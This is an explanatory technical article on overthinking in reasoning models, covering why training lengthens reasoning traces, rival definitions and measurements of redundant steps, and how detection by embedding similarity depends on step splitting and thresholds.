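# Overthinking in reasoning models: finding redundant steps by semantic similarity

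## Reasoning models and how texts are compared

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose intermediate text anyone can read. Such models generally do better than ordinary language models on mathematics, programming and logic. They also tend to keep writing after they have reached the answer, which researchers call overthinking. One way to find the redundant steps is to convert each step into a list of numbers, measure how close it is to the list for the previous step, and treat a very close pair as a sign that the second step repeats the first. This method takes little compute, but it sometimes marks the wrong steps. Understanding why requires knowing how models come to write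 such long texts and what it means for two pieces of text to be "close".

### What a trace looks like and what it costs

A trace is the full text of the intermediate reasoning that a model writes for one question. The training template in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has the model put the trace inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, so software can easily separate the two. A trace contains trial calculations, changes of plan, checks, and many sentences that begin with "Wait".

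Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked R1 for the sum of 2 and 3. The response ran to 936 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one, the unit in which language models read and write). They cut it into "solutions", meaning passages that each contain an explicit answer. Six of the passages go as follows:

| Passage | What happens in it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
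| 1 | Restates the question, counts 2 apples and then 3 more, gets 5 | 158 |
| 2 | Counts the same sum on fingers | 64 |
| 3 | Starts at 2 on a number line and moves 3 units right | 67 |
| 4 | Considers whether "plus" could mean something else, then adds 3 and 2 in the other order | 154 |
| 5 | Adds 2 oranges to 3 bananas | 46 |
| 11 | Adds the numbers once more and declares itself satisfied | 32 |

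The answer appears within the first 158 tokens, along with the remark that it seems correct, and the other 778 tokens never change it. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, reached 5 after 39 tokens of a 901-token response to the same question, then redid the sum in binary and in Roman numerals. Both models are old now and the question is trivial, but the pattern also occurs on real problems. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reproduces a case from a Bytedance study in which a model had the right answer after 500 tokens and used another 452 on cross-checks and rewording.

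A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the network, so a trace twice as long takes at least about twice the computation. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) note that longer traces use more processor time and energy and delay the answer, and that users routinely wait tens of seconds for its first word.

Reasoning traces can be expensive. OpenAI does not show customers its models' reasoning text but charges for it at the same rate as visible output. It says a response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. A request that reaches its token limit during reasoning can cost money without returning any visible text. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed GPT-6 Astra at $50 per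 million output tokens, so a 20,000-token trace would cost $1.

Customers have some control over how much OpenAI's models reason, through effort settings that range from "none" to "max" depending on the model. OpenAI also says its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. But an effort setting applies to the whole response and does not show which steps were unnecessary, and outsiders cannot identify those steps while the reasoning text is hidden. Studying them directly therefore requires a model with a readable trace, such as R1 or QwQ.

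### How training makes traces long

Much of the length comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the model is then updated to make the high-scoring ones more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek scored whether the final answer was correct and whether the response kept to the required format. It did not score the response's length or the quality of its steps.

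For each question the model wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 responses follow the format and 4 have the right answer. Each correct response then gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the whole text of a correct response more likely, including any rechecks that came after the answer. A 40-token response and a 900-token response that both end in "5" get the same reward. Zhai and colleagues prove, for an idealised model, that such a reward never favours stopping.

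During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at some point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Over the same period, accuracy on the AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation. That is a little too strong, since both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

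Later work shows the role of such settings more clearly. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a trillion-parameter model on the same kind of two-part reward. Untrained base models write short responses, so the team encouraged longer ones. They summed the training loss over all tokens without dividing by response length, which reinforced long correct responses more strongly, and raised the length limit in stages from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The traces became so long, with redundant steps and circular logic, that training became unstable. To compress them, the team kept the shortest correct trace for each question, had the model remove segments it classified as redundant, and retrained the base model on what remained. After that, they divided the loss by response length.

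Their side experiments on a smaller model suggest the same thing. With the same starting model and data, an algorithm that computes its loss per response produced little growth in response length. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 made responses much longer but increased reward only marginally.

In the experiments of *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), by contrast, plain GRPO training on questions about sound made responses shrink almost to nothing, because the model could earn the reward with a short guess. So a reward for correctness alone does not necessarily make traces longer. Their length also depends on the task, the loss and the token limit, and in mathematics it has mostly increased.

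None of this explains why a model uses 936 tokens to add 2 and 3, a sum that needs no practice. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) examines problems like this, which the model already solved every time. Both fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning made the responses longer, on training and test problems alike. Words typical of reasoning also became more frequent on easy and hard problems in parallel. The proposed explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on hard problems makes these words more likely everywhere, and each such word tends to start another stretch of reasoning whether or not the question needs it. The parallel rise is to be expected if this explanation is right, but does not prove it.

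### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To find the repeats in a trace automatically, a program needs a measure of whether two pieces of text have the same content. Matching words, the obvious candidate, can miss repeats that are worded differently. This method gives every word in the vocabulary its own coordinate and describes a sentence by how often each word occurs in it. The sentences "so the total is five" and "hence the sum equals 5" each become a long list of zeros with five ones. They mean the same thing but share only the word "the", so they score 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical word counts.

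An embedding is also a list of numbers, or vector, but a neural network computes it from the text and aims to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used in the experiments in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), turns each sentence into 384 numbers. People can't easily interpret the individual numbers, but they can compare sentences by where their vectors lie relative to each other.

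The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, the numerator is $12+12=24$ and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. It is 0 for $(3,4)$ and $(-4,3)$, which are at right angles, and −1 for $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$, which point in opposite directions.

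The similarity of $(3,4)$ and $(30,40)$ is $250/(5\times 50)=1$, even though the second vector is ten times as long as the first. Stretching a vector multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so only direction affects the similarity. This is useful when comparing word counts, because pasting a text in twice doubles every count without adding content. Programs often scale all embeddings to length 1 beforehand. The similarity is then the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the squared distance between two vectors is $2-2\cos\theta$, so the nearest vector is also the most similar.

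Two random directions in 384 dimensions have a cosine of about 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{384}$, or roughly 0.05, so a value of 0.85 does not arise by chance. But two steps of one trace share a subject, a vocabulary and usually the same symbols, so they should be fairly similar even when neither repeats the other.

What counts as similar depends on how the embedding model learned. Developers gather a large number of text pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a title and its article, or two wordings of one statement. The network embeds a batch of these pairs, and training adjusts it so that each text lies nearer to its own partner than to the other texts in the batch. This is contrastive training. A common form of the loss for text $i$, where $s_{ij}$ is its cosine similarity to the $j$-th candidate partner and $\tau$ is a small constant, is

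$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Suppose that, in a batch of three with $\tau=0.1$, a text has similarity 0.5 to its true partner and 0.4 and 0.1 to the other two. The fraction is then 0.72 and the loss 0.33. If training raises the similarity to the partner to 0.9 and lowers the 0.4 to 0.2, with the third still at 0.1, the fraction exceeds 0.99 and the loss falls to nearly zero.

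This formula does not measure logical relations between texts. A question and its answer count as a pair even though the answer contains something the question lacks. When the texts to push away are the rest of the batch, most of them are about other subjects, so a network can reach a low loss by distinguishing algebra from cooking without learning to distinguish one line of algebra from the next. Developers can add harder examples to counter this, but general-purpose training does not guarantee that a network learns the finer distinction.

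### From close vectors to redundant steps

If the embedding of a step is very close to that of an earlier step, the later step probably adds no new content. The code in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* applies this inference in a few lines. It embeds every sentence of a trace, finds each sentence's highest similarity to any earlier sentence, and counts the sentence as redundant if that value exceeds 0.85. Other schemes compare each step only with the one just before it. Such a check costs very little, since OpenAI charges $0.02 per million tokens for its cheapest embedding model, 1/2,500 of the price of GPT-6 Astra's output.

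The inference can fail in two ways. One is a false flag, which marks a necessary step as redundant. Suppose a trace tests cases one by one, first "for n = 3 the remainder is 1" and then "for n = 4 the remainder is 0". The sentences differ by two digits, and their embeddings may well be nearly identical, yet the second could settle the problem. Cosine similarity has no safeguard against this error, but *CoTJudger* (2026), which has a language model look for redundant steps, instructs the model that a step producing a new intermediate result is probably not redundant, however much it resembles an earlier one.

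The opposite error is to miss a repetition and count a redundant step as new. In its trace for 2 plus 3, R1 settles the answer with apples, then works through the sum again with fingers, a number line, and oranges and bananas. The wording of these steps differs so much that a detector might treat each one as new content.

Lowering the threshold catches more loosely worded repeats but also flags more necessary steps. The researchers who used 0.85 chose it as a strict setting because lower values let in too many false positives. As a check, they read 100 traces per dataset and ranked the models by how repetitive the traces seemed. Their ranking agreed best with the automatic one at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.85. This supports using the score to compare models, but it is much weaker evidence that any single flag is correct, since errors on individual sentences can average out over a hundred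 traces.

A missed repetition wastes some tokens, but a false flag can lose the answer if a system acts on it by ending the trace. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) shows both effects in a comparison of an embedding-based detector with two that use no embeddings. One of the two was a small language model, given four worked examples, that judged whether each step was redundant given the one before. It rarely flagged a step, and stopping when it did saved 8.2% of tokens. The other, a fine-tuned detector of the same general kind, saved 39.9%, but accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points, as one would expect if it was cutting off reasoning that the model still needed. The embedding-based detector saved 27.9%, and accuracy rose by 1.3 points on average.

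## What counts as overthinking and how much of it there is

Chen and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of overthinking in December 2024. They collected responses to a question asking for the sum of 2 and 3, and to three sets of mathematics problems: ASDIV (elementary school), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH500 (500 high-school competition problems). A separate language model split each response into solutions, and the team recorded which solution first contained the correct answer. Of the responses that contained the correct answer, more than 92% had it in the first solution.

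They turned this into a score, outcome efficiency, which measures how much of a response the model needed to reach the correct answer:

$$\text{outcome efficiency}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{solved}}\frac{c_q}{t_q}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of questions, $t_q$ is the number of tokens in the response to question $q$, and $c_q$ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. The sum covers only the questions whose response contains a correct answer. QwQ-32B-Preview's response to 2 plus 3 scores 39/901, or 4.3%.

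Results on real problems were less extreme. On MATH500, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 52.3% and R1, which a later revision of the paper added, scored 51.0%. These scores reflect both wasted tokens and wrong answers, because a wrong response counts as zero. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, writes a single solution, so its score of 75.4% is its accuracy. Dividing the scores of QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 by their accuracies removes most of the effect of wrong answers. The result suggests that, on average, the share of tokens in correct responses that came after the first correct answer was about 44% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 47% for R1.

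A second score, process efficiency, is the share of a response's tokens that belong to solutions using a strategy new to that response. GPT-4o grouped the solutions by strategy. For 2 plus 3, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 13 solutions using seven strategies, and 323 of the 901 tokens were in solutions with a new strategy, for a score of 36%. Across the three problem sets, QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 scored between 62% and 71%. The second solution used a new strategy less often than the third, because the models tended to recheck the first answer by the same method before trying another.

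If a model confirms its answer by an independent method, outcome efficiency counts the check as waste, but process efficiency does not. Later definitions of overthinking differ even more.

### Rival definitions

Chen and colleagues start counting waste when the correct answer appears in the text, but a model may be able to give the answer before it writes it down. Zhai and colleagues test for this by truncation. They cut a correct trace after its first step, then after its second, and so on. At each cut they insert the marker that ends the reasoning, open an answer box and let the model write at most 64 more tokens. If $A_k$ is this trial answer after $k$ of the $N$ steps, and $a^*$ is the correct answer, then

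$$k^*=\min\{k\in\{1,\dots,N\}:A_k=a^*\},\qquad \rho=1-\frac{k^*}{N}$$

The redundancy $\rho$ is the largest share of a trace's steps that can be cut from the end with the model still answering correctly. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* uses a variant based on the first trial answer that matches the model's own final answer, right or wrong, so it also covers traces that end in an error.

A single trial answer can be right by luck. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, therefore draw 16 trial answers at every cut, including a cut before the first step, and record the fraction $P(k)$ that are correct. They take the shortest prefix (opening part of the trace) with the highest accuracy:

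$$k^\circ=\min\{k:P(k)=\max_j P(j)\},\qquad \text{OR}=1-\frac{L(k^\circ)}{L(N)},\qquad \text{AD}=P(k^\circ)-P(N)$$

$L(k)$ is the number of tokens in the first $k$ steps. The overthinking ratio (OR) is the share of tokens written after the best point, and accuracy degradation (AD) is the accuracy lost by continuing from that point to the end.

Another approach compares whole traces. Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *THOUGHTTERMINATOR*, sample several answers to each question $q$ in a dataset $D$ and measure their lengths $\ell_q$:

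$$O_{\text{env}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}\left(\max \ell_q-\min \ell_q\right),\qquad O_g=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q\in D}\left(\text{mean}\,\ell_q-\min_{\text{all models}}\ell_q\right)$$

The local score $O_{\text{env}}$ compares the lengths of one model's longest and shortest traces, and the global score $O_g$ compares the model's average trace length with that of the shortest correct trace from any model tested. Neither score shows which parts of a trace are unnecessary. A model that always wrote 5,000 tokens would have a local score of zero, even if it needed far fewer.

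In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) look for the smallest set of steps $S^*$, taken from anywhere in the trace, from which the model gives the same answer as from the full trace. They define redundancy as $1-|S^*|/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps in the full trace. An exact search would have to try $2^N$ subsets, so they delete one step at a time, starting with the least harmful, until any further deletion would change the answer.

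The simplest deletion test removes one step, keeps the others and checks whether the answer changes. Zhai and colleagues also ran this leave-one-step-out test, and they call a step critical if removing it makes the answer wrong.

### One trace under six definitions

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 72 has. It writes ten steps of 20 tokens each, and someone samples 16 trial answers at each point where the reasoning is cut off. These numbers are invented.

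| Step | Content | Correct trial answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing written yet | 4 |
| 1 | Restates the question, decides to factor 72 | 6 |
| 2 | 72 = 2³ × 3² | 12 |
| 3 | The number of divisors is (3 + 1)(2 + 1) | 14 |
| 4 | That makes 12 | 15 |
| 5 | Starts a list as a check: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | 15 |
| 6 | Completes it: 9, 12, 18, 24, 36, 72, twelve in all | 16 |
| 7 | Wonders whether 72 itself should count | 13 |
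| 8 | Decides that it should | 16 |
| 9 | Multiplies 4 by 3 again | 16 |
| 10 | States the answer, 12 | 16 |

Suppose also that the model's most likely answer is wrong until step 2 and right from then on, that its shortest correct trace for this question is 60 tokens long, and that this trace is its longest.

| Definition | What it keeps | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning after the first correct answer | Steps 1 to 4 | 60% |
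| Longest removable tail | Steps 1 and 2 | 80% |
| Excess over the shortest correct trace | 60 tokens | 70% |
| Shortest prefix with the highest accuracy | Steps 1 to 6 | 40% |
| Smallest sufficient set of steps | Step 10 | 90% |
| Steps deletable one at a time | No step is critical | 100% |

Most of these definitions count the list in steps 5 and 6 as waste, but it makes the model's answer more reliable. The smallest sufficient set is just the statement that the answer is 12, which is enough to get the answer but not to prove it. None of the six definitions gives special treatment to step 9, the only plain repetition in the trace. They measure how much of the trace the model could do without, which can include steps that repeat nothing.

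### What the tests find

The published figures differ about as much as those in the example. Several of the studies include R1-Distill models, which are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Source | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | R1, QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Longest removable tail | 61% to 93% of steps |
| Zhai and colleagues | The same four | Steps deletable one at a time | Over 90% |
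| *Stop When Reasoning Converges* | Five open models, 7 to 32 billion parameters | Text after a trial answer first matches the final one | 41% to 52% of tokens |
| Guan and colleagues | Six open models, 4 to 32 billion parameters | Text after the shortest most accurate prefix | 41% to 74% of tokens, mean 64% |
| Chowdhury and Manocha | Three open models and GPT-5 | Steps outside the smallest set found | 46% of steps on average |
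| Pu and colleagues | Five open reasoning models | Longest trace minus shortest | 2,923 to 13,662 tokens |

The figure of 61% to 93% comes from 60 GSM8K problems and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem and model. It covers only the 1,880 of 2,520 traces that ended in the correct answer. Redundancy fell as problems got harder, but on the hardest level of MATH-500 it was still between 46% and 85%. It also varied widely between traces. In one R1 trace, on a problem about converting between number bases, the model needed all 45 steps. In another, it needed only the first of 86 steps, which already answered the question, and the rest went over the same question in a dozen different ways.

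*Stop When Reasoning Converges* probably gets lower figures partly because it includes harder problems, such as those from the AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Counting tokens instead of steps explains little of the difference, because when Zhai and colleagues measured redundancy in both words and steps, the two figures never differed by more than five percentage points.

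The leave-one-step-out figure is the most dramatic but the weakest evidence. Zhai and colleagues tested 11,549 deletions, and only 205 made the answer wrong. But deleting one step usually leaves the conclusion in place. In a separate test, an outside model (GPT-4o-mini) saw only the last 5% of QwQ-32B's traces and gave the right answer every time. The deletion test may therefore mostly measure whether the answer still appears in the trace. Chowdhury and Manocha point out that it also misjudges duplicates. If a trace contains the same essential step twice, deleting either copy does no harm, so both look unnecessary even though the model needs one of them.

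Chowdhury and Manocha avoid that mistake by deleting steps cumulatively. Their procedure is meant to stop before the answer changes, but the reduced traces gave the original answer in only 86% of cases, so the check during deletion and the final check sometimes gave different results. The choice of steps still clearly matters, because with 40% of steps removed, the model kept its answer 84% of the time when the procedure chose the steps and 57% of the time when they were chosen at random.

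Guan and colleagues' study is the largest, with 963 questions and 16 traces per question from each model. Their ratio depends on the number of trial answers. With only four per cut, several prefixes often tie for the highest score and the study uses the earliest, which gives a ratio of 74.7%. With 16, the ratio is 64.3%. It was still falling between 12 and 16, so more trial answers would probably lower it further. The ratios for two traces by the same model on the same question also differed by 20 percentage points on average.

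All the truncation tests use the correct answer, or at least the model's final one, to find the best place to cut, but a system that stops a model in use has neither available. As a simple substitute, Zhai and colleagues stopped R1 once two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because R1 often restates an intermediate result before doing the last calculation.

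The models in these studies are mostly small, open and from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how much the frontier models of late 2026 overthink. Even Guan and colleagues, writing in October 2026, used models from 2025. GPT-5 is the only closed model in the table, and OpenAI hides its reasoning, so its traces must be the visible steps it wrote on request, about ten per problem. The amount of overthinking also varies between models of similar size. In Guan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had a ratio of 41%, while the other five were between 65% and 74%. It also wrote the shortest traces and had the second-highest accuracy.

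### Could the model have answered without the trace?

In six of Zhai and colleagues' eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median trace needed only its first step. But their shortest prefix contains one step, so $k^*$ is 1 even if the model could have answered from the question alone. For example, R1 wrote 141 steps for a seating problem but could already give the answer after the first, which only sets up the calculation. Either it did the rest of the calculation internally, or it did not need the first step either. It may also have memorized some answers, since GSM8K and MATH both date from 2021.

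Guan and colleagues include the missing control. With no reasoning at all before the trial answer, their six models averaged the following:

| Benchmark | No reasoning steps | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.1% | 94.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% |
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% |

The models reach most of their MATH500 accuracy without a reasoning trace, but little of their AIME accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, guessing among the four options would already give 25%.

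But a model given no reasoning steps can still reason in its answer, since Guan and colleagues allow up to 4,096 tokens for each trial answer and their mathematics prompt asks for step-by-step work. In *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026), R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 82.1% on GSM8K with its thinking phase skipped, against 90.6% with it, and wrote 242 tokens per problem, down from 1,214. On MATH-500 it scored 80.0% without the thinking phase and still used 1,020 tokens. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reached 91.8% on MATH-500 in this mode, only 2.6 points below its normal score, with about half the usual tokens. Skipping the thinking phase does save tokens, but a model that writes a thousand tokens has moved its reasoning into the answer and shortened it. The same applies to the 64% figure, which counts tokens in the trace but not those in the trial answer.

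Zhai and colleagues' limit of 64 tokens leaves almost no room for this. A better control would combine that limit with a zero-step cut, but each of the two studies uses only one of them.

As another check, Zhai and colleagues gave the same prefixes to GPT-4o-mini, and redundancy fell from 61–93% to 31–60%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on MATH-500, it fell from 91% to 31%. They suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style of trace. It may also be better than GPT-4o-mini at finishing the problem. In either case, the original model could often do without the remaining steps before the text contained enough for GPT-4o-mini to find the answer. The GPT-4o-mini figures have the same gap as the others, since it may be able to answer some GSM8K problems unaided.

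On easy problems, then, much of the measured surplus is the first derivation, which the model could have shortened or skipped. A detector that looks for similar steps has no basis for flagging a first derivation, so even a perfect one would find less surplus than was measured.

### Wordy and harmful overthinking

Continuing after the answer usually only wastes tokens, but sometimes a model talks itself out of a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, separate these cases. They draw a trial answer after every line of a trace, and also before the first, and find the earliest correct one. If the final answer is also correct, they call the rest of the trace verbose overthinking. If the final answer is wrong, the overthinking is harmful. The harmful rate is

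$$H=\frac{\text{questions with a correct trial answer somewhere but a wrong final answer}}{\text{all questions}}$$

An ideal stopping rule that always ended the trace at the first correct trial answer would raise accuracy by exactly $H$.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Harmful rate | Accuracy with ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 84.7% |
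| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 72.2% |

These rates are almost certainly too high as estimates of how often a model works out the correct answer and then abandons it, because a trace counts if it contains even one correct trial answer. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged 125 lines, and a model that switches between four options for that long is likely to land on the right one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is rare, but a model that considers several candidates over hundreds of lines can still include the right one without good reason to prefer it. AIME 2025 also has only 30 questions, which makes its rate imprecise.

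Caldarella and colleagues argue against the luck explanation. In their tests on questions about images, harmful overthinking was about twice as common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) as when it chose from a list (11%). Pure guessing should produce the opposite pattern. This is fair evidence that luck is not the full explanation, though questions without options may also be harder and leave more room for real mistakes.

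Guan and colleagues' accuracy degradation is a useful comparison because one lucky correct answer among 16 trial answers barely changes it. It averaged 4.9 points on the AIME across their six models, far below 33%. The models and the exact questions differ, but the gap is so large that many of the "lost" answers were probably ones the models could not reach reliably.

The overall figure of 9.0 points is probably still too high, because it comes from picking the best of many noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 20 cuts, about as many as a typical GPQA trace had. With 16 trial answers per cut, the highest-scoring cut will average about 73%, so the model will seem to have lost 23 points when it has lost none. GPQA had the largest measured loss, 17 points, and some of that must be this effect. MATH500 had the smallest, 1.8 points, even though 79% of its tokens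 came after the best prefix, so the amount of surplus text is evidently not closely related to the loss in accuracy.

Harmful overthinking does happen, though. In one of Caldarella and colleagues' examples, a model looks at a picture of a wall and correctly counts six missing bricks. It then wrongly says that two are missing on the right side and changes its answer to five. A language model classified 4,842 harmful traces from the image tests, most often attributing the errors to misread pictures and faulty logic, and rarely to arithmetic. The remark about the right side is new content, so a repetition detector would be unlikely to flag it. The detector could prevent the error only if the model had repeated itself earlier and the system had stopped it then.

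### The proof that stopping is never optimal

Zhai and colleagues argue that overthinking follows from rewarding only correct answers, and offer a proof. In their setup, a problem of difficulty $K$ requires $K$ successful advances. At each step, the reasoning model can stop and answer, idle (for instance by rephrasing), or try to advance, which succeeds with probability $p$. The reward is 1 if the model has made at least $K$ successful advances when it stops and 0 otherwise, regardless of the number of steps $T$. Their theorem is that no policy (rule for choosing the next action) with a finite expected $T$ maximises the expected reward.

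The proof starts with any policy whose expected $T$ is finite. Such a policy makes some finite number $M$ of attempts, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^M$, which is more than zero, so the policy sometimes fails. The proof then changes the policy so that, whenever it would stop with fewer than $K$ successes, it keeps trying until it has $K$. The new policy succeeds with probability 1, so the old one was not optimal.

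The proof fails if the model can detect whether its attempts succeeded. The policy "advance until you have $K$ successes, then stop" always succeeds and needs $K/p$ attempts on average, which is six for $K=3$ and $p=1/2$. So it is optimal and has finite expected length, which contradicts the theorem. The error is in the expression $(1-p)^M$, which is valid only if the number of attempts does not depend on their outcomes, whereas this policy stops because enough attempts have succeeded. The proof is also inconsistent on this point, since its improved policy has to count successes.

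The theorem does hold for a model that cannot detect its own progress. Such a model may have fallen short wherever it stops, so one more attempt always helps a little. But the benefit shrinks quickly. With $K=1$ and $p=1/2$, the probability of failure after ten attempts is only 1 in 1,024. The optimum in this case is to continue forever, which counts as success under the formula even though the model never gives an answer. Real models fall somewhere in between, since they can detect only imperfectly whether they are right.

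The proof also assumes that an extra step can fail to help but can never undo a success, which rules out harmful overthinking. If continuing can turn a right answer wrong, a reward for correctness does favour stopping at some point. The proof assumes no token limit either, whereas in actual training a trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets no reward.

Rewarding only correctness still does not encourage short traces, but such training does not necessarily produce long ones, and it did not in the audio experiments.

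The model also shows why redundancy is not always waste. Zhai and colleagues define redundancy in it as $1-K/T$. A policy that never idles and stops at the third success, after six attempts, has a redundancy of 50%. The three failed attempts contributed nothing to the answer, but the policy could not have predicted which ones would fail.

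## Splitting a trace into steps and scoring their similarity

A similarity score needs only the text of the trace, whereas the tests described so far need extra answers from the model or a comparison with other models, and most also need the correct answer. A program splits the trace into steps, embeds each one, compares some of the embeddings, and flags any step whose similarity to an earlier step exceeds a threshold. The result depends heavily on where the program splits the trace, which pairs it compares, and what threshold it uses.

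### Where one step ends

Researchers have no agreed definition of a step, as *TRACES* (2026) notes in its survey of the options. The smallest common unit is the sentence. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which set a threshold of 0.85, uses sentences, so each of its flags points to a single statement. *TRACES* objects that one step of a mathematical argument often takes several sentences. Splitting by sentence also turns remarks like "Let me check that" into separate steps. If a model writes such a remark ten times, the method will flag nine of them, though deleting those nine would barely shorten the trace.

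Most work splits traces at blank lines instead, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). Reasoning models write blank lines without being told to, and finding them takes one line of code. In October 2025, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reported that few people had tested whether these splits fall in sensible places. Two later checks are fairly encouraging. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labelled paragraphs by the kind of mental process they contain, and 82.2% contained exactly one. On a sample of 100 traces, switching from paragraphs to sentences raised that share from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the average number of pieces per trace from 112 to 182.

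*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) used three language models to judge 200 blank lines from each of two datasets. The models labelled a change of topic across the blank line in 33.5% and 28.0% of cases, and within a paragraph in only 2.5% and 1.0%. So a paragraph rarely mixes topics, but about 70% of blank lines fall in the middle of a thought. This matters for a detector that compares neighbouring paragraphs, because two paragraphs from the same thought will tend to be similar even if neither repeats the other.

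The placement of blank lines also depends on how a model formats its output. If it uses single line breaks, the whole trace may be split into only a few very long steps. If it puts a blank line around every equation, a single derivation is split into fragments. *Reasoning Jury* reduces this fragmentation by cutting at a blank line only when the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

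Certain words can also mark step boundaries. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, start a new step at each "Alternatively". They found "Wait" too frequent and ambiguous, and "Let me verify" too rare. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a separate, longer list of words for each model and merges pieces shorter than about 100 characters. On 545 traces, 91.5% of the resulting pieces matched a segmentation by GPT-5 Mini. Nearly all the others contained two or more steps.

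The remaining methods fix the number of pieces. One can divide a trace into, say, 15 equal parts, or merge neighbouring paragraphs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) merges paragraphs evenly until at most 100 steps remain, to limit computation. A trace of 250 paragraphs becomes 50 steps of two paragraphs and 50 of three.

| Cut | Typical step | Usable while the model is still writing | Main weakness |
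|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | One statement or remark | Yes | Breaks up arguments, counts filler |
| Blank line | One paragraph | Yes | Depends on formatting |
| Marker word | Everything up to the next "Alternatively" | Yes | Words differ between models |
| Equal length | A fixed fraction of the trace | No, the total length must be known | Cuts through sentences |
| Merged paragraphs | Several paragraphs | Not if the merging depends on the total | Mixes ideas |

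### How the size of a step changes its score

Larger pieces can look more alike even when they have no content in common. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each sentence vector in a trace has length 1 and combines a part common to the whole trace, such as its subject and symbols, with an individual part at right angles to all the others. Any two sentences then have the same similarity $c$. If the vector of a merged piece is the average of its $m$ sentence vectors, two pieces with no sentence in common have similarity

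$$\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/m}$$

Averaging preserves the common part and shrinks the individual parts. With $c=0.4$, the similarity is 0.40 between single sentences, 0.67 between three-sentence pieces and 0.87 between ten-sentence pieces. At a threshold of 0.85, a detector would flag every ten-sentence piece after the first, even if the trace never repeats itself.

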